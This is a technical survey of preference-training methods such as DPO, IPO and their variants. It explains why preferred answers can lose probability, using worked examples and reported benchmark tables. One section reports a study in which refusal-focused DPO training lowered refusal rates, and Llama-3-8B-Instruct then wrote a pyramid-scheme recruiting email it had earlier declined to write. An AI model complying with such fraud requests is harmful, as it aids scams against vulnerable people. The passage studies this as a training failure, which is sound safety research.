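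Two groups have compared all five on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. Meng and colleagues trained the Mistral model, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama model in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
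| Before preference training | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| SLiC | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.4% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 25.9% |

SimPO beats DPO by 6.4 points in its developers' own test and by 0.8 in the other. IPO trails DPO in both, even though its loss has a finite target. The ranking can change with the task. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained on general preference data, scored 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

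### Why unanimous choices defeat the KL penalty

The β in the DPO loss comes from RLHF's KL penalty, and a large β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. Azar and colleagues show that it fails to do so when one answer always wins. The Bradley–Terry formula then requires an infinite difference in reward, which is still infinite after dividing by β, so the best policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero however strong the penalty is. This can happen even if people would often disagree about the answers, because a dataset with one judgement per pair looks unanimous.

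Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and the first always wins. DPO's optimum gives the first answer 100% for every β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1, so the developer can use τ to choose how far the policy moves. Azar and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained small policies on three consistently ranked answers. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO kept some on the others when the penalty was strong.

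"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the difference between DPO and IPO to what each method maximises. Both objectives can be written as a reward for beating other answers, minus a KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO's reward is the log-odds of winning, which has no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%, so the penalty always has some effect.

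In theory RLHF has the same weakness as DPO, but in practice the reward model offers some protection. Developers regularise it, so it underfits unanimous choices and gives finite scores. If it scores the preferred answer 3 points above the rejected one, which corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, then with β at 1 the second stage multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by only about 20. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. A developer can still stop DPO early, but then how far the policy moves depends on the length of training as well as β.

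Azar and colleagues also prove that the IPO loss has exactly one minimum, provided that the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can produce. The loss is a quadratic function of the answers' logits, and it is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit. Softmax cancels that constant, so adding it doesn't change the answers' probabilities.

The coverage assumption is essential. If three answers are possible and the data compare only the first two, every policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, however much probability it gives to the third. Preference datasets usually contain only a handful of the countless possible answers to each prompt, so in practice IPO limits the gap between two answers' probabilities without determining the probabilities themselves.

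When comparisons overlap, IPO's fixed target can also shrink the gap between two answers as evidence for their ranking grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers data in which answer 3 beats answer 2 and answer 2 beats answer 1. If the target gap is t, IPO places answers 1 and 3 2t apart. Adding a comparison in which answer 3 beats answer 1 shrinks that gap to 4t/3, because IPO's target for that pair is also t.

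### Optimal policies that abandon the training answers

Fisch and colleagues work out which policies minimise the DPO loss when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each answer. To bring the loss to zero, a policy must reduce every rejected answer's probability to zero, but it only has to keep each preferred answer's above zero. Some optimal policies therefore put nearly all their probability on answers absent from the data.

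For example, a policy could give the preferred answer a probability of 0.001, the rejected answer 10⁻⁵⁰ and all other answers the remaining 99.9%. With β at 0.1, its DPO loss is about 0.00002, far below the 0.585 of policies A and B. With β at 1, the loss would be the same if the rejected answer had a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can change how quickly training approaches such a policy but cannot rule it out.

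They argue that real training resembles this setting more than it might seem to, because preference datasets often have only one judgement per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are examples. The assumption of a separate parameter for each answer is less realistic, since a language model uses the same weights for all its answers and training on one pair also affects others. Training also starts from a sensible reference model and usually stops long before the loss reaches zero. The result establishes that the loss permits these policies, but leaves open whether training finds them. Preferred answers do often lose probability in real training, for reasons that depend on how the weights change at each step.

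### When DPO and RLHF differ despite unlimited data

If the data contain enough disagreement, the best gaps are finite. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. But their proof assumes the policy can give any probability to any answer. A real network has a limited number of weights, and changing one answer's probability can force a change in another's.

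Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three answers and one adjustable number, θ. The answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Raising θ makes the second-best answer more likely and the best answer less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst one. Judges prefer the middling answer 73% of the time, as the difference in reward implies. DPO can match this only by raising θ, which makes the best answer less likely. With β at 2, the results are roughly as follows:

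| | Middling answer (reward 2) | Best answer (reward 3) | Worst answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |
| RLHF with the correct rewards | 23.0% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 2.13 |

DPO leaves the model worse than it was, while RLHF lowers θ and improves it. This happens because DPO finds the weights that best reproduce the recorded comparisons, so pairs that appear more often count for more, whereas RLHF optimizes the average reward of the answers the policy would write. If most of the comparisons had been between the best and middling answers, DPO would have lowered θ too.

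The proof assumes unlimited choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, perfect optimisation and a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The first two assumptions favour DPO, so neither scarce data nor poor training can explain the failure. A large β is less typical of real training, but the failure in this example doesn't depend on it. With β at 0.1, DPO would give almost all the probability to the middling answer and get an average reward of about 2, while RLHF's average would approach 3.

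A language model is much less restricted than a model with a single parameter for three answers, but even with billions of weights it cannot set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. Gopalan and colleagues tested a modified loss on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The loss includes extra variables to absorb reward differences that the policy can't express. It generally beat DPO, and did especially well when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits their explanation, since a model with fewer adjustable weights is more restricted, though the extra variables might also help in other ways.

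Yang and colleagues propose a different condition. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy favours the preferred answer in every pair. That policy has a gap of g_ref + (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β, so it may favour the rejected answer if the reference model strongly does. For instance, if the rejected answer starts out 30 times as likely as the preferred one, the reward difference is 1 and β is 1, the optimal policy still makes the rejected answer about 11 times as likely as the preferred one.

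The "only if" half of the proof uses pairs with a single fixed label. It shows that widening the gap beyond RLHF's optimum would lower the DPO loss, but with fixed labels this is true whether or not the condition holds. If judges choose the preferred answer 73% of the time and the data record both outcomes, DPO's best policy also makes the rejected answer 11 times as likely. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the two methods differ when data are unlimited and judges sometimes disagree. The difference comes from the unanimous labels that Azar and colleagues had already identified.

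The condition still helps us judge what a low DPO loss means. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a preference dataset violated it when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the reference model and β was 0.1. The reward term in the formula averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7. Differences in length probably account for much of that spread, since longer answers have lower probabilities.

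DPO also gives a pair less weight as its gap grows. If the gap starts at −46.7, the σ factor in that weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Training can therefore nearly stop while the rejected answer is still more likely.

To test whether a poor reference model makes this worse, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest, which gave length-corrected win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Training the same starting models with a margin added to the loss gave 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, so the poor starting point cannot fully explain DPO's low scores.

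## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

A preference loss allows policies that give the preferred answers little probability, but whether training produces one depends on the steps it takes. Each step moves the model's weights in the direction that most quickly widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. This also changes the probabilities of answers outside the pair, and some of those may gain more than the preferred answer does.

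### Three tokens and one hidden state

Take a prompt that calls for a one-token answer. Each token's logit is W · h, where W is its unembedding and h is the hidden state. The softmax total cancels from the gap:

log P(No) − log P(Never) = (W_No − W_Never) · h

The gradient of the gap with respect to h is therefore W_No − W_Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state along this difference vector. That raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points the same way, whatever the token means.

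Suppose there are only three tokens, with unembeddings (2, 0) for Yes, (−1, 1) for No and (−2, 0) for Never, and the hidden state starts at (−1, 3). The difference vector, No minus Never, is (1, 1), and each step below adds it to the hidden state once.

| Steps | Hidden state | P(Yes) | P(No) | P(Never) | Gap between No and Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 3) | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2 |
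| 1 | (0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 5) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 8 |
| 4 | (3, 7) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.000005 | 10 |

No's unembedding is at right angles to (1, 1), so its logit stays at 4. Each step adds 2 to the logit of Yes and subtracts 2 from the logit of Never. At first, most of the probability that Never loses goes to No. After the first step, Never has almost no probability left, so No becomes less likely as Yes becomes more likely. The gap between the logits of No and Never still widens by 2 at every step, even at the step where Yes becomes the most likely answer.

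Real training also changes the unembeddings, pulling No's vector towards the hidden state and pushing Never's away. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues) proves that if training on one such pair changes only the unembeddings, the preferred token's probability does not fall. With the numbers above, training the unembeddings and the hidden state at the same rate would keep No the most likely token. So the example shows how displacement can happen, but it takes experiments to find out whether the effect of the hidden state's movement outweighs that of the unembeddings in a real model.

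### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues ran the experiment on three open models, using prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give one-token answers, then trained it for 100 steps on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. They repeated this for ten prompts per token pair and discarded any run in which the loss rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

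| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall under DPO | Tokens of different meaning that gained under DPO | Fall under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | 0.62 to 0.59 |
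| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | 0.91 to 0.66 |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" with a space before it. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite. IPO has a finite target for the gap, but it moves the hidden state along the same difference vector, and the preferred token's probability fell under IPO too. The falls were mostly smaller, but the IPO runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the two columns aren't a fair comparison of the loss functions.

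These results rule out several earlier explanations. A single training pair has no other examples to conflict with, and an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn it. The initial fine-tuning isn't necessary either. Without it, training Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes over No still lowered the probability of Yes from 0.94 to 0.10.

The shift to opposite meanings has a geometric explanation. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, so moving the hidden state along No's vector should favour words like "no". But subtracting Never gives the difference vector another component, at right angles to No. Razin and colleagues found that this component was longer than the one along No in all six cases. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16.

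The table shows each run at its worst point, but the model often recovered with further training. After 5 steps of DPO on No over Never, OLMo-1B's probability for Yes had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, other spellings of "no" had gained the most. By step 100, forms of the preferred word had gained the most in all six cases. But an ordinary training run uses each pair in only one or a few steps, so it could end before the model recovers.

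### Overlapping gradients

Yuan and colleagues give a more general condition, which covers answers of any length and all the weights at once. Let u be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and v the gradient of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step moves the weights along u − v, which changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

preferred: C(‖u‖² − u · v)

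rejected: C(u · v − ‖v‖²)

where C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on the weight DPO gives the pair. The preferred answer loses probability if u · v is larger than ‖u‖², and the rejected answer gains if u · v is larger than ‖v‖². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, C‖u − v‖², which cannot be negative.

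With C set to 1, three pairs of gradients can widen the gap equally while doing quite different things to the answers:

| u (preferred) | v (rejected) | u · v | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The same condition explains the three-token example if u and v are gradients with respect to the hidden state. At the start, u · v is −0.21, so "No" becomes more likely. After three steps, u · v is 3.5, which is greater than ‖u‖² (2.5), so "No" becomes less likely.

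Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's gradient is often larger than the preferred answer's, as in the table's second row, where both answers lose probability. One likely reason is that a token's log-probability has a larger gradient when the token is unlikely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly describes research on DPO's tendency to prioritize lowering the rejected answer's probability.

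Shared wording can make the gradients overlap. Suppose the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives the word "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The upward push on that word's logit in the preferred answer is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push in the rejected answer is proportional to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Because the model uses the same weights in both places, the downward push can outweigh the upward one, and the preferred answer then loses probability on a word unrelated to the preference. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared words are more likely after the preferred word than after the rejected one. The preferred answer loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

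Researchers tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer's log-probability rose when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers also included the word "sentiment", and fell further when they included "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were nearly parallel.

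The theorem that training doesn't make a preferred one-token answer less likely assumes frozen hidden states, so it doesn't conflict with the drops in probability seen in OLMo, Gemma and Llama. Together, the results suggest that displacement has more than one cause. Changes to the hidden states can make tokens outside the pair more likely, and when answers are longer, the words they share can also become less likely.

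### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

Computing two gradients for every pair in a large dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which only requires running the model on each answer. Let H be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H′ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

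CHES = H · H′ − ‖H‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition, but uses sums of hidden states instead of gradients. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. In the exact expression for the change in that probability, each product of two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers found that, on average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so they simplified the expression by setting them all to 1.

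To check this, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models separately on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the subsets' scores exactly matched the order of the changes in the preferred answers' likelihood. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the falls. So shared wording, although it had a real effect in the tweet experiment, predicted displacement poorly in ordinary preference data.

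The score also partly measures length. If H is (3, 1) and H′ is (2, 2), the score is 8 − 10 = −2. If the rejected answer is twice as long and H′ becomes (4, 4), the score rises to 6, although H′ still points in the same direction. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between hidden states on this dataset were positive, so longer rejected answers usually raised the score. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B was two hair-braiding tutorials, of which the preferred one had 268 tokens and the rejected one had 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B paired a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token non-answer. A second version of the score corrects for length by dividing each sum by the number of tokens.

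*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs of answers that the model represents similarly as weak evidence about what people want, possibly still useful but unsuitable for direct training with a loss that widens the gap between the two answers.

Training on other prompts can make the preferred answer's probability fall further. Suppose one prompt's preferred answer is Yes, and another pair in the dataset prefers Sure to Maybe. If the two prompts have similar hidden states, training on the second pair also raises the probability of Sure on the first prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that this lowers the probability of Yes whenever Sure is already more likely than Maybe on the first prompt, even though the two preferences do not conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this kind of spillover between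 related answers in different pairs. In its experiments, training on one pair alone made answers similar to the preferred one more likely, but with many pairs the updates interfered with one another.

### How refusal training produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues next looked for displacement in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own answers.

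The training was meant only to teach refusal, yet Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Before training, Llama had twice declined, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. As with No over Never, the two answers share the property the developer wants, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes that property. The remainder may have little to do with refusing.

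The researchers compared three alternatives. The first was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. The second was to add an imitation term for the preferred answers. The third was to use answers from other models, pairing one that people had labelled a refusal with one they had labelled a non-refusal.

| Training data and loss | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
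|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| All pairs, DPO with imitation | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Filtered pairs, DPO | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with imitation |
| Human-labelled pairs, DPO | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

The imitation term made the refusals in the data more likely, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though the preferred answers still became much less likely. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability makes a particular answer about a trillion times less likely. But there are many ways to word a refusal, so the model can refuse more often while almost never using the exact words in the data.

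The reason filtering worked is less clear. The filter tended to remove pairs in which both answers refused or both complied. The remaining pairs caused less displacement and contained more information about whether to refuse, and the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. Refusal rates dropped whether the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers. Keeping up to 15% of the original pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell when the researchers kept more.

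IPO again gave similar results. Training on all pairs lowered the preferred answers' log-probabilities by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, so IPO's finite target for the gap did not prevent the drop.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, based on how DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected answer. They tracked many answers during DPO, including rewordings of both answers in each pair, and found that none became more likely. They argue that most of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely.

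This follows from the softmax function. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, where B is the preferred answer and D the rejected one. A step of size 1 has these effects:

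| | A (most likely) | B (preferred) | C | D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Pushing D down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Pushing D down and B up | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

When the step only pushes D down, D loses less than 0.01 in probability, but A gains 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The effect is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely and one other answer dominates. If the step pushed A down instead, B, C and D would all gain probability.

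A DPO step pushes B up as well as pushing D down. In the table's last row, the two pushes cancel for the logits of A and C, so only B's logit rises, only D's falls, and B's probability doubles. Razin and colleagues raise this point against Ren and Sutherland, whose proof covers one-token answers with fixed hidden states. In that setting, the upward push cancels the squeeze, so the preferred answer cannot become less likely. Squeezing therefore causes displacement only in combination with something else.

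Longer answers could provide that help. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining tokens from different hidden states, so the two pushes may not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when the upward push and the order of tokens are considered.

Their account also predicts that DPO should work better on answers the model wrote itself, known as on-policy data, because these are less likely to have very low probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which making the rejected answers more likely before DPO slowed the later decline in the probabilities of other answers. But on-policy data is not enough to prevent harm, since the refusal experiment used each model's own answers and harm still occurred.

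Later research has developed the squeezing account, but the dispute is not fully settled. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that the damage occurs once a rejected answer is already extremely unlikely. Lowering its probability further teaches the model little about the preference but still moves probability between other answers. *SPS* (2026) reports the same squeezing in reinforcement learning with GRPO.

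Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse the effect through curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move. An ordinary training step shrinks the model's error fastest in the directions of highest curvature. A step that pushes an answer down makes the error grow fastest in those directions. The researchers trained a small classifier to choose class 0 out of three classes, then trained it to avoid class 1. Class 2 also became less likely, and only class 0 became more likely.

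Luo and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B on preference data with an optimiser designed to limit this growth. The preferred answers became more likely than under ordinary training, and the model's most confident answers stopped gaining probability. These results are better evidence than the classifier that squeezing matters in real training, because they come from full DPO runs. However, the optimiser also strengthens the upward push on preferred answers, so the improvement may not come from reduced squeezing alone. Luo and colleagues also treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, although the preferred answer can become less likely without squeezing, as No did in the three-token example.

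A single training step may also be a poor guide to a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from a trained model and then went back through its saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they estimated whether the upward push on preferred answers and the downward push on rejected ones moved the model towards those final answers.

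In a method that only pushes answers down, the push moved the model steadily towards its final answers. In DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the downward push did not clearly do this on prompts like those in the training data, where most of the movement came from the upward push. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward push at first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them, while the upward push did the reverse. The downward push may therefore help DPO generalise to new prompts, and removing it to avoid squeezing could weaken that generalisation. However, this analysis tests only what moves a model towards its final answers, which may be good or bad.

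### When displacement is harmless

In open-ended conversation, the preferred answer is just one of many good ones, so the answers that become more likely are often as good as the one that becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues point to DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that most displacement there is benign. Yuan and colleagues note that when both answers come from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more likely.

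Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few answers are correct and almost any probability the preferred answer loses goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains why several groups had seen DPO lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. The harm also depends on how far the probability falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers towards zero. This would be harmful if the preferred answer were a proof that the developer wants the model to reproduce, but could be harmless if it were one of a thousand polite greetings.

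The preferred answer's log-probability isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it fell both in the run that cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half and in the filtered run that raised that rate. The researchers had to sample new answers from the trained models and check whether they were refusals.

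## Ways to stop the preferred answer from losing probability

To keep preferred answers from losing probability, a developer can change the loss or the training pairs. Most of the new losses add an anchor, so that the loss depends on the preferred answer's own probability as well as the gap between it and the rejected answer's. Whether this improves the model depends on how good the preferred answers are compared with what the model already writes.

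### Losses that count the preferred answer's level

Write s(y) for β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the scaled change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The DPO loss is then −log σ(s(y) − s(y′)). Four changes to it are:

- **Imitation term:** add −α log π(y | x), the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, with weight α.
- **DPO-Positive (DPOP):** subtract λ max(0, −s(y)) inside the σ, a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer is less likely than it was under the reference model.
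- **DPO-Shift:** multiply s(y′) by a number f slightly below 1, so that pushing the rejected answer down earns less.
- **Bounded-DPO:** replace the rejected answer's probability π(y′ | x) with the mixture λπ(y′ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y′ | x).

The table applies these methods to the earlier example, in which the preferred answer starts with probability 0.30 and the rejected one with 0.10. Policy A moves the preferred answer to 0.90 and the rejected one to 0.03. Policy B moves them to 0.03 and 0.001, and policy C to 0.03 and 10⁻²⁰. β is 0.1 throughout.

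| Loss | Before training | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.016 |
| DPO with imitation, α = 1 | 1.897 | 0.690 | 4.091 | 3.522 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 1.256 | 0.049 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.020 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

All four changes make A better than B, but only the imitation term and Bounded-DPO also make A better than C. Under DPOP, a policy can offset a tenfold fall in the preferred answer's probability by making the rejected answer another 100,000 times less likely. Under DPO-Shift, multiplying both probabilities by k changes the quantity inside the σ by (1 − f)β log k. At f = 0.95, this is only a twentieth of the change from multiplying the preferred answer's probability alone by k.

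Bounded-DPO limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected answer loses probability, because the mixture can never fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y′ | x). With λ at 0.5, the rejected answer's term can shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 and no further, so eliminating that answer lowers the loss no more than doubling the preferred answer's probability would. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, proves that the preferred answer keeps at least (1 − λ) of its original probability, or 0.15 in this example. The proof assumes one pair and a loss that falls at every step. In a full dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee doesn't extend to each pair.

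The imitation term has a different drawback, which is that it can outweigh DPO's own term. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, which are common settings, DPO's upward push on the preferred answer has a weight of 0.05 at the start and less as the gap widens, while the imitation term's weight stays at 1. Cho and colleagues argue that any α large enough to fix DPO's problem makes the imitation term dominate. When they plotted the loss for one pair, it behaved like DPO's with α at 0.1, worked well at 1, and favoured policies far from the reference model at 10.

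They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme test. DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers. The imitation term pushed the probabilities of the preferred answers towards 1 but moved the model far from its starting point. DPOP and Bounded-DPO raised the probabilities of the preferred answers while keeping the model close to the reference model, so DPOP worked here even though its loss permits policies like C.

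In ordinary training runs the differences were small. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with imitation | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

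Bounded-DPO came first each time. But Cho and colleagues ran each setting once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could explain differences of about one point.

*DPO-Shift* shows more clearly how raising the preferred answer's probability can narrow the gap between the two answers. The method uses a factor f below 1 to weaken the push on the rejected answer. Compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) times u · v, the dot product of the two answers' gradients. The method therefore helps when the dot product is positive, which is also when DPO is most likely to lower the preferred answer's probability. For Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, the dot product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs. But for 81.7% of pairs, the weaker push also produced a smaller gap than DPO would have. Setting f to 1.05, which strengthens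 the push, soon made the model write unreadable text.

With f at 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so it typically gave each token a probability of about 22% instead of 5%. But it scored slightly lower than DPO, 6.44 to 6.51, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded out of ten. An f of 0.9 scored 6.74, and an f of 0.5 scored only 6.12. On Qwen 2-7B, no fixed f beat DPO, but raising f from 0.95 to 1 during training did.

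### A push that weakens in both directions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, trace the problem to how log-probabilities respond to training. Training a model to imitate a token pushes the token's logit up with strength 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so the push weakens as the token becomes likely. Training that lowers the token's log-probability pushes the logit down with the same strength, so the push grows as the token becomes rarer. DPO weakens this push only when the gap between the two answers grows. In mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, the gap can stay too small to do this.

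Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss gives each token a push that is strongest when its probability equals the reference model's and fades on either side:

- 1 − π, if π is at least π_ref
- π(1 − π_ref)/π_ref, if π is below π_ref

If the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.4, the push lowering that token's probability starts at 0.6. Once the probability falls to 0.04, the push is 0.06 under BNF, but would be 0.96 under the ordinary loss. BNF treats each answer separately, so it needs neither pairs nor a β. It is no longer a contrast objective, because it ties each token's probability to the reference model's.

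The formula also applies to preferred tokens, so if other training examples lower a preferred token's probability from 0.4 to 0.04, the push to restore it is just as weak. BNF makes large falls less likely but does little to reverse them.

Mao and colleagues compared it with other losses on three models. The table shows length-corrected win rates against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions. CPO is a DPO-like loss with an imitation term.

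| | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B: Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 54.9 | 87.9 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 77.3 | 88.5 |
| CPO | 44.6 | 79.2 | 28.1 | 42.3 | – | – |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 77.5 | 88.0 |

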